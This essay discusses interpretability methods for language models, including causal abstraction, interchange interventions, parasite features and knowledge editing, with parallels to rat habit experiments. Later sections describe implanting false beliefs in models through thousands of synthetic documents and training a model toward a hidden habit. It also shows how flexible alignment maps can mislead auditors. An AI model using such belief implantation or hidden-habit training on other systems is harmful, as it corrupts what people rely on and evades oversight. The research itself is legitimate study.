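Psychologists sometimes test abstract thinking by showing two pairs of objects and asking whether the same relation holds in both. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the obvious algorithm for this task to explain what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. Let L be 1 if the left pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and let R be the same for the right pair. The answer is yes if L = R. Each of the three comparisons is an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. (XOR, its opposite, outputs 1 when they differ.)

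A small network, adapted from one of their examples, can do the same job. Each object is a number, with x₁ and x₂ on the left and x₃ and x₄ on the right. Two neurons hold the positive parts of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so they add up to the size of the left difference, a = |x₁ − x₂|. Two more do this for the right difference, b. Later neurons compute |a − b| − 0.99(a + b) and replace a negative result with 0. A final value of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no.

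An experimenter can use an *interchange intervention* to test whether the left-hand neurons play the role of L. This involves running the network on two inputs, copying the activity of those neurons from one run into the other, and letting the altered run finish.

| Run | a | b | Final value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 0, 0 and right 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Left 1, 0 and right 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
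| Top run, with the left-hand neurons copied from the run below it | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The algorithm predicts this change because L is 1 and R is 0 in the top run, and copying L = 0 from the other run makes L and R equal.

An algorithm A is a *causal abstraction* of a network N if such predictions always come true under one fixed translation. In symbols,

τ(N after i) = A after ω(i),

where i is an intervention on the network, τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. In practice researchers try a sample of interchange interventions and report the share in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. This share is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. For a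 yes/no task, guessing would score about 50%.

The test looks like what a realist needs, because a large-model description and a small-model description would imply different results for the same experiment. If every object is a 0 or a 1, the task has only 16 possible inputs, so a network could instead store a table of 16 answers. It would behave identically, but it probably wouldn't have a state that means "the left pair matches", so copying states between runs should give the wrong answers.

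Trained networks are rarely as tidy as hand-built ones. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the two-pair task, researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to L and R, but did find L and R after rotating the coordinates of a layer. For example, if one neuron held L + R and another held L − R, neither would hold L alone, but half their sum would equal L. Taking the sum and difference of the two pendulums' positions was a similar change of coordinates. A translation from a network's internal states to an algorithm's variables is called an *alignment map*, a term unrelated to AI alignment. Researchers usually find the map by training it. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the map until interchange interventions in the new coordinates give the predicted answers, then score it on interventions they held back.

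Allowing translations also means that some strange circuits count as implementing the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two internal variables. One records whether the left pair matches and has no effect on anything. The other holds the final answer, computed from all four inputs in a single step. Nothing in this circuit seems to compare the right pair by itself. But R can be recovered from the two variables, since it is 1 exactly when they are equal, and under that translation the circuit implements the three-comparison algorithm. To make L equal to 1, however, an experimenter has to fix the useless variable at 1 and also rewire the other one so that it records only whether the right pair matches. Geiger and colleagues still count this as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, though they agree that it would be a poor explanation of how the circuit works.

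### Counting explanations of XOR

XOR has only two inputs, so a network that computes it can be small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation instead of looking for a good one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They wanted to know whether interpretability researchers' existing standards would pick out a single explanation.

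Some researchers start by looking for a *circuit*, a subset of the neurons and connections that gives the right answers on its own, and then work out what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, so that the gates were consistent with the neurons' activity and with each other. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

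Some of these interpretations come from the choice of cutoff between false and true. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. It can be read as an OR gate if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, or as an AND gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2. Both interpretations fit the same activities, and either works as long as the gates assigned to later neurons are consistent with it.

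Other researchers start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for it in the network. XOR can be computed in different ways. For example, "either, but not both" and "this without that, or that without this" give the same answers but have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR up to the depth they considered. They tested two algorithms on the network and found perfect mappings for both, including 159 minimal ones in total. A mapping is perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The minimality condition avoids counting a mapping separately when a wider one includes it.

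The number of circuits may make the problem look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network can contain two copies of an algorithm. A circuit also passes their test by giving the right outputs, so the test checks only the behaviour of a part of the network. The two algorithms are a bigger problem for a realist, because they involve different intermediate results, and interventions on those results had the predicted effects for both.

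Larger networks had more explanations. As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers could check only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

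Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once from the same two inputs. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, then changed little. This gives realists some support. Fewer interpretations fit a few neurons when they have to compute several gates, much as it is simpler to describe a state as a stored fact when several procedures depend on it.

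XOR is also about the least demanding test possible. It has four inputs, so there are only 16 ways of copying a state from one run into another, and a language model can be tested on vastly more. We can therefore infer little from these numbers about how many explanations a language model has. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone. They couldn't search the rest. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be joined to each of the 3,209.

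### Rocks, walls and the triviality theorem

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a version of this problem when they argued that simple theories of what it is to implement a computation make the idea trivial. If implementing a program only requires a mapping from an object's states to the program's states, then a rock warming in the sun counts as running the program. The rock passes through a long series of slightly different states, and we can pair its first state with the program's first, its second with the program's second, and so on.

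David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation has to meet stricter conditions. The states of a program have components, such as the separate cells of a memory, and each component needs its own part of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the program requires, including in situations that never come up. The pairing covers only what the rock actually did, so it doesn't guarantee that the rock would have gone through the right states if the program had received another input.

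Causal abstraction imposes conditions much like these, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that such conditions aren't enough. If an alignment map can be any one-to-one function of each layer's states, then under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task.

The theorem needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must map different inputs to different states. For every layer and every output, some state of the layer must lead to that output. The network must be big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in a suitable layer, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer. The network must also perform the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable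 for modern networks, and they prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely maps different inputs to different states.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Every input produces a different pattern of activity in the layer, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from the pattern, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and store it in a separate coordinate. The other coordinates keep the remaining information. When an experimenter replaces the value, the map has to convert the altered coordinates back into neural activity. The assumption about outputs guarantees that there is a state of the layer from which the remaining layers produce the answer the algorithm predicts, and the map can convert the altered coordinates into that state.

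The 16-row table for the two-pair task is a simple example. Each row's number is its four inputs read as a binary number, so 0, 0, 0, 1 is row 1 and 1, 0, 1, 1 is row 11. The table's only internal state is the row number, but one can also identify a row by the left object in each pair together with L and R, which indicate whether the left and right pairs match. In row 1, both pairs begin with 0, the left pair matches (L = 1) and the right pair doesn't (R = 0). If we copy L = 0 from row 11 into row 1, both pairs still begin with 0 but neither matches, so the inputs must be 0, 1, 0, 1. That is row 5, where the stored answer is yes, as the three-comparison algorithm predicts.

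Every other interchange intervention on L or R works too, so the table scores 100% as an implementation of the algorithm it was supposed to be an alternative to. This is possible because the alignment map now compares the pairs. Anderson's recipe for rival theories of mental images similarly moved the missing computation into a conversion. A conventionalist can fairly say that if any alignment map is allowed, intervention gives no reason to prefer the small-model description to the table.

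Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps in practice. In a network trained on the two-pair task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest where the network makes its comparisons. But more flexible maps scored close to perfect in every layer, and the most flexible got over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. Only one of the three algorithms tested fits Geiger and colleagues' description of the maps as strikingly hard to find. In that algorithm, the network copies the first object before doing anything else. Accuracy for it stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

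They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, in versions with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names come up in the same order the second time. Only the versions with 160 million weights or more learned the task. Yet before training, when the weights were still random, the alignment was perfect at every size. The theorem applies only to networks that do the task, so it doesn't cover these untrained ones.

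A realist can also use these experiments, because how complicated a translation has to be is a fact about the network, even if every network has some translation. In the largest version, the researchers needed an eight-layer map to get near-perfect scores throughout training, but one or two layers were enough late in training. Linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained network, and their scores rose roughly as its performance on the task did.

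### Linear maps and parasite features

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers already use linear ones, such as rotations, partly because later parts of a network can easily read information that is stored linearly. Linear maps would rule out the trick with the 16-row table, since no weighted sum of the inputs can indicate whether two of them match. But they may also rule out some ways that networks store information. Small networks trained to repeat sequences have stored a symbol's position in the size of a pattern of activity and its identity in the pattern's direction, and no linear map can separate the two. Some evidence suggests that language models also store information non-linearly, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no large model in which researchers had confirmed this by intervention.

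In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that linear maps can also produce high scores for the wrong reason. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so the altered model behaves exactly like the original. Yet a linear alignment map can make interventions support the absurd hypothesis that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

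Let g be the activity of the extra neuron, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let v be a quantity that the language model uses to choose the verb, which is "is" when v is well below 0 and "are" when v is well above 0. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so v is −3 for both. Copying g from one sentence to the other doesn't change v, so the verb stays the same. But suppose the alignment map uses the coordinates g and q = v − 3g. This map is linear and invertible, and an experimenter who uses it will copy g while holding q fixed.

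| State | g | q | v = q + 3g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | 0 | −3 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −6 | −3 | is |
| The man, with g copied from the woman | 1 | 0 | 3 | are |

If g goes up by 2 and q stays the same, v has to go up by 6. The neuron still does nothing, but the choice of what to hold fixed has tied it to something that does. In general, if h is the network's state, an intervention of this kind changes the base run to

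h(base) + [r · (h(source) − h(base))] w.

The map reads the difference between the two runs along the direction r and writes it along the direction w. Here it reads only g, but it adds 3 to v for every 1 it adds to g. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever some direction separates two groups of inputs, pushing the state along another direction changes the output, and the groups are compact enough that copying within a group does no harm. With a rotation, r and w have to be the same direction, so a rotation can't amplify a small difference. It can still create parasites, but only under stricter conditions.

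Many real language models have directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects. Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make gender control the verb's number in a version of Pythia with a billion weights. They used a rotation followed by a linear map that acts on just two coordinates, which is barely more flexible than a rotation. The interventions had strong effects across layers, clearly stronger than with rotations alone. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best of these maps made the target verb form about 17 times as likely relative to the other, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium the two kinds of map did about equally well, so rotations may have been finding parasites there too.

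A competent language model continues "the woman" with "is", so we can reject the gender hypothesis without looking inside the model. Addition is a harder case. To add 27 and 64, people usually add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1. Researchers had proposed that the language model Llama 3.1 8B might also use a carry, since it gets over 99% of such two-digit sums right. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable that behaved like this, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that worked with high accuracy.

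The map seems to be a parasite. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions it used, Llama still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A further experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained maps that used the same difference between sums with and without a carry, but made it change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. Nobody thinks that Llama changes its answer by 7 when it carries, so the success of the map that changes it by 10 isn't much evidence that Llama carries either. Llama might still carry in some way that these maps don't capture.

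Anyone who reports a high interchange accuracy, including an auditor, therefore needs to disclose which maps they allowed. But the parasitic cases also differ visibly from the ordinary one. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. When the researchers trained a map on genuine agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects were already in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Realists want a signature of this kind, although its meaning is open to dispute. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues had described a similar illusion, in which an intervention worked through a normally dormant direction. Wu and colleagues replied that this didn't make the explanation unfaithful, and that the explanation still allowed prediction and control. Sutter and colleagues think the fault is joining two directions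 that have no causal relation in the network, but they admit that causal independence inside a network is hard to define.

### New names, new words and new currencies

Geiger and colleagues don't restrict maps in advance to solve the problem. If the goal is only to explain one fixed behaviour of one system at one time, they find it hard to see what anyone could demand beyond control over that behaviour under some translation. But people who have seen a small sample of what a system does usually also want to know what it will do with other inputs, or after further training. Tasks also tend to have vague boundaries.

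Suppose a child can do the two-pair task with shapes and faces. If the child is using the general algorithm, they should also be able to do the task with arrows once they can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If they can't, the hypothesis was wrong or too broad. Geiger and colleagues expect an algorithm to predict such cases only if the states that implement it are native to how the system works, so that new objects lead to the right states without the experimenter's help. They cite some evidence from language models. In one study, researchers used linear maps to find the variables in a language model's method and could then better predict how the model would perform on variations of a task. For example, the task might be to decide whether a price falls between two numbers, and the variation might change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

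This requirement does rule out some spurious maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. The map had presumably learned how to handle particular names instead of finding a variable for their order.

It doesn't catch every parasite. Sutter and colleagues built another for sentences like "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", which Llama had to classify as positive or negative. Their map made the topic control the verdict, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. They trained it on nouns such as "movie" and "dinner", then tested it on new nouns, such as "concert" and "breakfast", and new adjectives. In these new sentences, copying the topic from one to another still made the intended verdict about 37 times as likely relative to the other.

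A mapping can predict the effects of interventions on words outside its training data and still be spurious. The topic hypothesis fails because it gets undisturbed sentences wrong, since Llama presumably still classifies good food as good. The carry hypothesis gets undisturbed sums right and also passed the test on sums held back from training. It took a removal experiment and the maps for other numbers to show that it was spurious. A realist should want a description to pass all of these tests, since each has missed something.

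Conventionalists may reply that someone still has to choose the tests. Geiger and colleagues partly agree. They think good explanations depend on the interests of the people who use them, and that the right restrictions on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. But choosing a test doesn't fix its result. Someone's decision to care about Turkish lira, for example, doesn't determine whether a given mapping predicts what the network does with lira.

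### Living with several explanations

Perhaps nobody needs a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that, on a pragmatic view, two incompatible explanations are both acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. An engineer who wants to change the output of an XOR network can use any of the 159 mappings.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that success on one set of tests is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass those tests and fail elsewhere. For example, researchers can often make a language model refuse requests by pushing its internal state in a certain direction. This proves that the direction is one way to produce refusals, but not that the model normally refuses that way, so someone who relies on it may be surprised by a new kind of request. Joshi and colleagues judged that about half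 of 186 claims, drawn from 50 papers on the insides of networks, could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. The papers often described *a* circuit that was sufficient for some behaviour as if it were *the* circuit.

They don't conclude that researchers must find the one true explanation. Evidence usually picks out a class of explanations that the available methods can't distinguish, and researchers can be confident about the invariants, meaning whatever all the explanations in the class have in common. The class also depends on what the researchers can do. A magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a related approach. It allows for several alignment maps between one network and one algorithm, and uses the abstract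 representations to compare the circuits of different networks.

The magnet suggests a limit to the pragmatic defence. Two of the mappings for XOR might place the same variable in different neurons. Both predict the results of every interchange intervention that Méloux and colleagues tried, but their predictions may differ if one of those neurons fails or if someone trains the network on another gate. If they do differ, further experiments could distinguish between the mappings.

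Interchange interventions also do not test the model directly. They replace temporary states, such as the result of comparing the left pair, but leave the stored content that makes up the model unchanged. In the hand-built network for the two-pair task, copying activity between runs reveals the steps of the inference procedure without altering any weights. A direct test of the model has to change something the network has stored.

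## Changing one belief and watching what else changes, in animals and language models

Suppose a kitchen assistant, human or artificial, learns that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. If it stores the temperature once and works out everything else from it, its recipes, its advice about burns and its estimate of how quickly bakery ovens wear out should all change. If it stores a finished answer to each question, only its answer about the temperature should change. This experiment applies Davies's common-cause criterion and, unlike copying activity between runs, tests the stored content itself.

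Psychologists ran experiments of this kind on rats long before language models existed. They couldn't rewrite a rat's memory, so they taught the rat something new about its food and checked whether it behaved differently at a lever.

### Spoiling a rat's food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an early version of the experiment, now called *outcome devaluation*, in 1981. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a form in which a rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a different flavour. Then, away from the levers, the experimenter makes one flavour unpleasant, for example by making the rat ill after it eats those pellets. Finally, the rat gets the levers back, but neither delivers food.

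A rat that remembers which lever produces which pellet can combine that memory with its new dislike, so it should avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour. A rat that has stored only how rewarding each lever has been should show no preference, because nothing has happened at the levers to change that record. The experiment uses two levers because illness or lack of food might make a rat press less in general, but would affect both levers equally.

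The final test must be run without food, because otherwise the rat could learn directly that a lever now produces something nasty. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had come to associate sucrose pellets with nausea ate far fewer of them. These rats still pressed the levers as much as rats without the aversion when pressing delivered nothing, but they pressed less once it delivered pellets again. They already disliked the pellets, but the dislike didn't affect their pressing until they experienced pressing and pellets together.

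Other rats do make the connection. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats that had eaten their fill of one food pressed the lever for that food less, even though neither lever was delivering anything. According to Akam and colleagues, rats usually respond to this kind of devaluation early in training but can stop responding to it after a lot of practice. Practice seems to do for the rat roughly what compilation does for a Bayesian network, which is to store the result of some reasoning so that it doesn't have to be repeated.

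A single rat can also show both results at once. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to their food pressed the lever as often as other rats did, but visited the food tray less. The aversion changed one action and not the other, so whether a rat has a model of its surroundings may be too coarse a question. The pressing shows only that the rat doesn't use its memory of what the lever produces when it presses, and it may still have that memory.

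### A choice with rare detours

A devaluation test yields few useful observations, so researchers developed the *two-step task*, which separates planning from habit over hundreds of trials. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the original version for people. A participant chooses between two pictures, each of which leads to its own second stage 70% of the time and to the other picture's second stage 30% of the time. At the second stage, the participant makes another choice, which may earn money, and the chances of earning it change slowly.

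Akam and colleagues found in simulations that planning does not earn more rewards in this version of the task. A planner got a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple habit learner on 55.8%, while choosing at random would give one on 50%. They therefore studied a simpler task in which planning does earn more rewards. Action A leads to place *a* on 80% of trials and to place *b* on the rest, and action B does the opposite. One place gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates swap every 50 trials.

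The most informative trials are the detours. Suppose someone chooses A, ends up in *b* and gets a reward. A habit learner gives the credit to action A and repeats it. A planner gives the credit to place *b* and switches to B, which usually leads there. To put numbers on this, let every value start at 0.5, and let each learner move the relevant value halfway toward 1 after a reward. The habit learner now values A at 0.75 and B at 0.5. The planner values place *b* at 0.75, and calculates the value of each action from where it leads:

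A: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55

B: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70.

A planner therefore tends to repeat a choice after a reward if the transition was common, and to change it if the transition was rare. After a trial without a reward, it does the reverse. Researchers have treated this pattern as evidence that the learner knows where its actions lead.

### A habit with four rows

Akam and colleagues showed that a learner can produce the same signature without predicting where an action leads. Their "reward-as-cue" learner uses only where the last trial ended and whether it was rewarded. It treats the four combinations as separate situations and learns by ordinary habit which action brings the most reward in each.

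| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

These rules work because a reward in *a* is evidence that *a* is currently the good place. If the odds were even before the reward, they are now 80% in favor of *a*. If we ignore the small chance that the places have just swapped, choosing A will then lead to a reward about 61% of the time, and choosing B about 39%. The rules remain correct after every swap, so the learner never has to revise them.

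In the detour, the learner chose A, ended up in *b* and got a reward, so it looks up "reward in *b*" and switches to B, just as the planner does. It matches the planner in the other three cases too. The table doesn't list the fact that B usually leads to *b*, but its answers depend on that fact, since switching to B after a reward in *b* is a good choice only because B usually leads there.

An experimenter can tell this learner from a planner by looking at earlier trials, because a planner's choice depends on several past trials and this learner's depends only on the last one. Akam and colleagues then built an imitator whose choices also depend on several trials. It keeps a running estimate of how likely it is that *a* is the good place, updates the estimate by Bayes' rule and follows a fixed rule of choosing A if *a* is probably better and B otherwise. Its choices looked very much like the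 planner's even over many trials, and it earned about as much. They could still tell the two apart by fitting both strategies to the simulated choices, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each strategy, whereas people usually complete about 200 trials of the original task.

This Bayesian imitator is hard to classify as either planning or habit. It keeps track of a hidden fact about its surroundings, namely which place is good, and Akam and colleagues call this "a form of world model". But it relies on a stored response to get there instead of using a prediction of where an action leads. They think the distinction between planning and habit may be better seen as a spectrum.

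If that is right, changing where actions lead can expose it. Akam and colleagues proposed occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A usually leads to *b*. A planner that learns where actions lead can adjust, but both imitators go wrong because their rules assume the old transitions. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) ran this version with 17 mice, which poked their noses into lighted holes for water over 230,237 trials. Behaviour differed radically from that in a version with fixed transitions, which suggests that fixed transitions had encouraged other strategies.

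The redesign also changes how a planner behaves. A planner must now learn the routes as it goes, and it tends to repeat an action after a common transition because the transition confirms that the action leads where it expected. The mice tended to repeat choices after rewards and after common transitions, but the interaction between the two on the last trial had no significant effect. Neither a pure planner nor a pure habit learner behaves like this. A mixture of planning and habit, with some forgetting and a tendency to repeat old choices, fitted the mice's behaviour best.

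Evidence from inside the brain supports the mixture. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex predicted which place an action would lead to. When the researchers interfered with that region using light, they disrupted the updating of plans but not the simple effect of reward on habit. A conventionalist can still write a longer table, with a row for every combination of good place and current routes. Akam and colleagues accept that this strategy is possible, but it would have to combine the history of rewards with the history of transitions, which is much more complicated to learn.

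### Editing one fact in a language model

Researchers can change a network's weights directly, so they can try to replace a fact without teaching it anything else. One well-known method, ROME, chooses a matrix of weights W in one layer and replaces it with

W + uvᵀ,

where u and v are lists of numbers. If the layer receives the internal state k, its output changes from Wk to Wk + u(v · k). States that have nothing in common with v pass through as before, so by choosing v to pick out one subject, such as a footballer, researchers hope to change a single fact about him.

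In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) checked what else changed after an edit. If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, he plays in a different league and lives in a different country, but he has the same mother. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME and two similar methods. They counted only successful edits, and only related questions that the network had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy on the related questions was between 38% and 66%. It was high when the question only used another name for the same person. In GPT-2, none of the three methods averaged more than 39% on questions that combined the edited fact with another one.

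If these networks stored finished answers, as they first seem to, the answers that nobody had edited should have survived, but many didn't. In GPT-2, the editing methods preserved fewer than 40% of the facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers that LLaMA, a larger network, gave after being edited with ROME. Only 20.5% were the old answer, and the rest were evasions such as "unknown" or other errors. Much of the failure therefore came from damage done by the editing, so it is weak evidence of how the network had stored its facts.

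LLaMA scored 29 percentage points higher on average when Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact instead of changing the model's weights. It could evidently draw many of the right conclusions when the fact was in the prompt.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give a reason why edits to the weights do worse. A network processes its input through layers in a fixed order. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" in one pass, it has to find the performer early enough for a later layer to look up the spouse. If the edit changes the performer in a late layer, the new name arrives too late for that lookup. When He and colleagues made the same edit more than once, accuracy on such questions rose by at least 15.5 percentage points and nearly doubled, though the network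 became somewhat less accurate on other facts and less fluent. So a network may need several copies of a fact to reason with it, a possibility that the choice between one stored fact and many finished answers leaves out.

### Two facts that never meet

A network can also store a fact and still be unable to use it. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained language models on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models recalled each fact perfectly. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, they usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. Forcing the first fact into earlier layers than the second, so that the model could look them up in the right order, didn't help.

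The same stored fact passes or fails the test of spread depending on whether the network can write before it answers. The failure is therefore hard to attribute to the model part of the decomposition, because the content is stored but the inference procedure can't always retrieve it. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a network represents "Hay" differently when it is about to produce the name than when it uses the name to look something up.

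The networks combined facts more easily when only one was invented and the other came from ordinary training, answering about 20% of these questions immediately. They could recall over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the ordinary ones, so a network that always combined the facts it could recall would have scored roughly 64%. Newer networks do better with facts from ordinary training. Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly without writing out any reasoning.

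A model can reach the same correct answer both by reasoning in two steps and by taking a shortcut. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and, as Balesni and colleagues report, found circuits of both kinds. A network like that would only partly update after an edit, because the edit would change one route to the answer and leave the other alone.

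### Teaching a false fact with documents

Researchers can also implant a false fact by training the network on thousands of documents written as if it were true, rather than by altering a few weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this *synthetic document finetuning* with a targeted weight edit called AlphaEdit and with the most convincing of 20 prompts. They used 24 false facts, most of them implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The finetuning used 40,000 documents about each fact and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

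One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F. To see how far it had spread, Slocum and colleagues asked the network to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the belief by telling the network that someone had trained it on something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and having another language model argue with it over four turns.

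| Method | Does the network use the fact in related tasks? | Does it keep the fact under pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, except for blatantly false facts | Often not |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | No |
| Documents | Yes, except for blatantly false facts | Yes, for most facts |

*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that several targeted editing methods, including ROME and some kinds of further training, changed networks' opinions only superficially, and that the networks tended to return to their old opinions when challenged.

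The success of the documents is weaker evidence for a single stored fact than it looks. Slocum and colleagues wrote them from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications, so a network could have learned many of the consequences directly from the documents. Training on paraphrases of the description made the fact generalize less well than training on varied documents, but we would also expect that if the network had stored the consequences as separate answers. On the other hand, writing oven software is very different from reading an article about cakes, and the false law of gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents probably didn't cover all of that.

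Results also varied from fact to fact and from question to question. The network that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. Slocum and colleagues looked for the same unevenness inside a smaller network, Llama 3.1 8B, by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal states, to separate false statements from true ones. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the network's original training data ended and three of five about earlier events. They caution that the network may not have disbelieved the falsehoods the probe detected, because the probe may have responded to the documents' frequent descriptions of things as surprising.

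It seems wrong to ask whether a language model as a whole is divided into a model and an inference procedure, because it may reason from a stored fact about baking but have little more than separate answers about gravity. It also seems wrong to ask this about the rats as a whole, since they avoided the food tray but kept pressing the lever.

There is a more deflationary explanation of partial spread, though. Training changes the weights by a small step, −ηg₁, where η is the size of the step and g₁ is the *gradient*, the direction in which the error on the new fact grows fastest. If g₂ is the gradient for a related question, the step changes the error on that question by about

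−η(g₁ · g₂).

When the gradients for two answers point in similar directions, learning one answer improves the other, whether or not the network infers one from the other. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes earlier work that used gradient similarity to analyse how edits spread. This similarity varies by degree, so the spread could too, just because questions share more or fewer weights. Consequences several steps away, such as the planets, are harder to explain this way than close associations.

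### Did the edit change the fact or the reasoning?

The test assumes that an edit changes the model and leaves the inference procedure alone. If the edit also affects how the network reasons, then a changed answer doesn't show that the answer depended on the fact. In the rat experiments, the second lever guards against a similar mistake. The equivalent for a network is to check its answers on topics that the edit should not have affected.

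In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a finished chat network, on documents meant to give it a hidden habit, such as a concern for animal welfare. They then asked it whether various unrelated things were real. Its estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%, and its estimate for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. Five sets of documents about false facts had a similar effect.

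One could describe this as a change to the model, which now contains many new falsehoods, or as a change to the inference procedure, which now treats almost anything as real. The second description is much shorter, which favours it by Dennett's standard. It also weakens the test, because a network that has become more likely to treat any claim as true might accept the consequences of a false fact for that reason alone.

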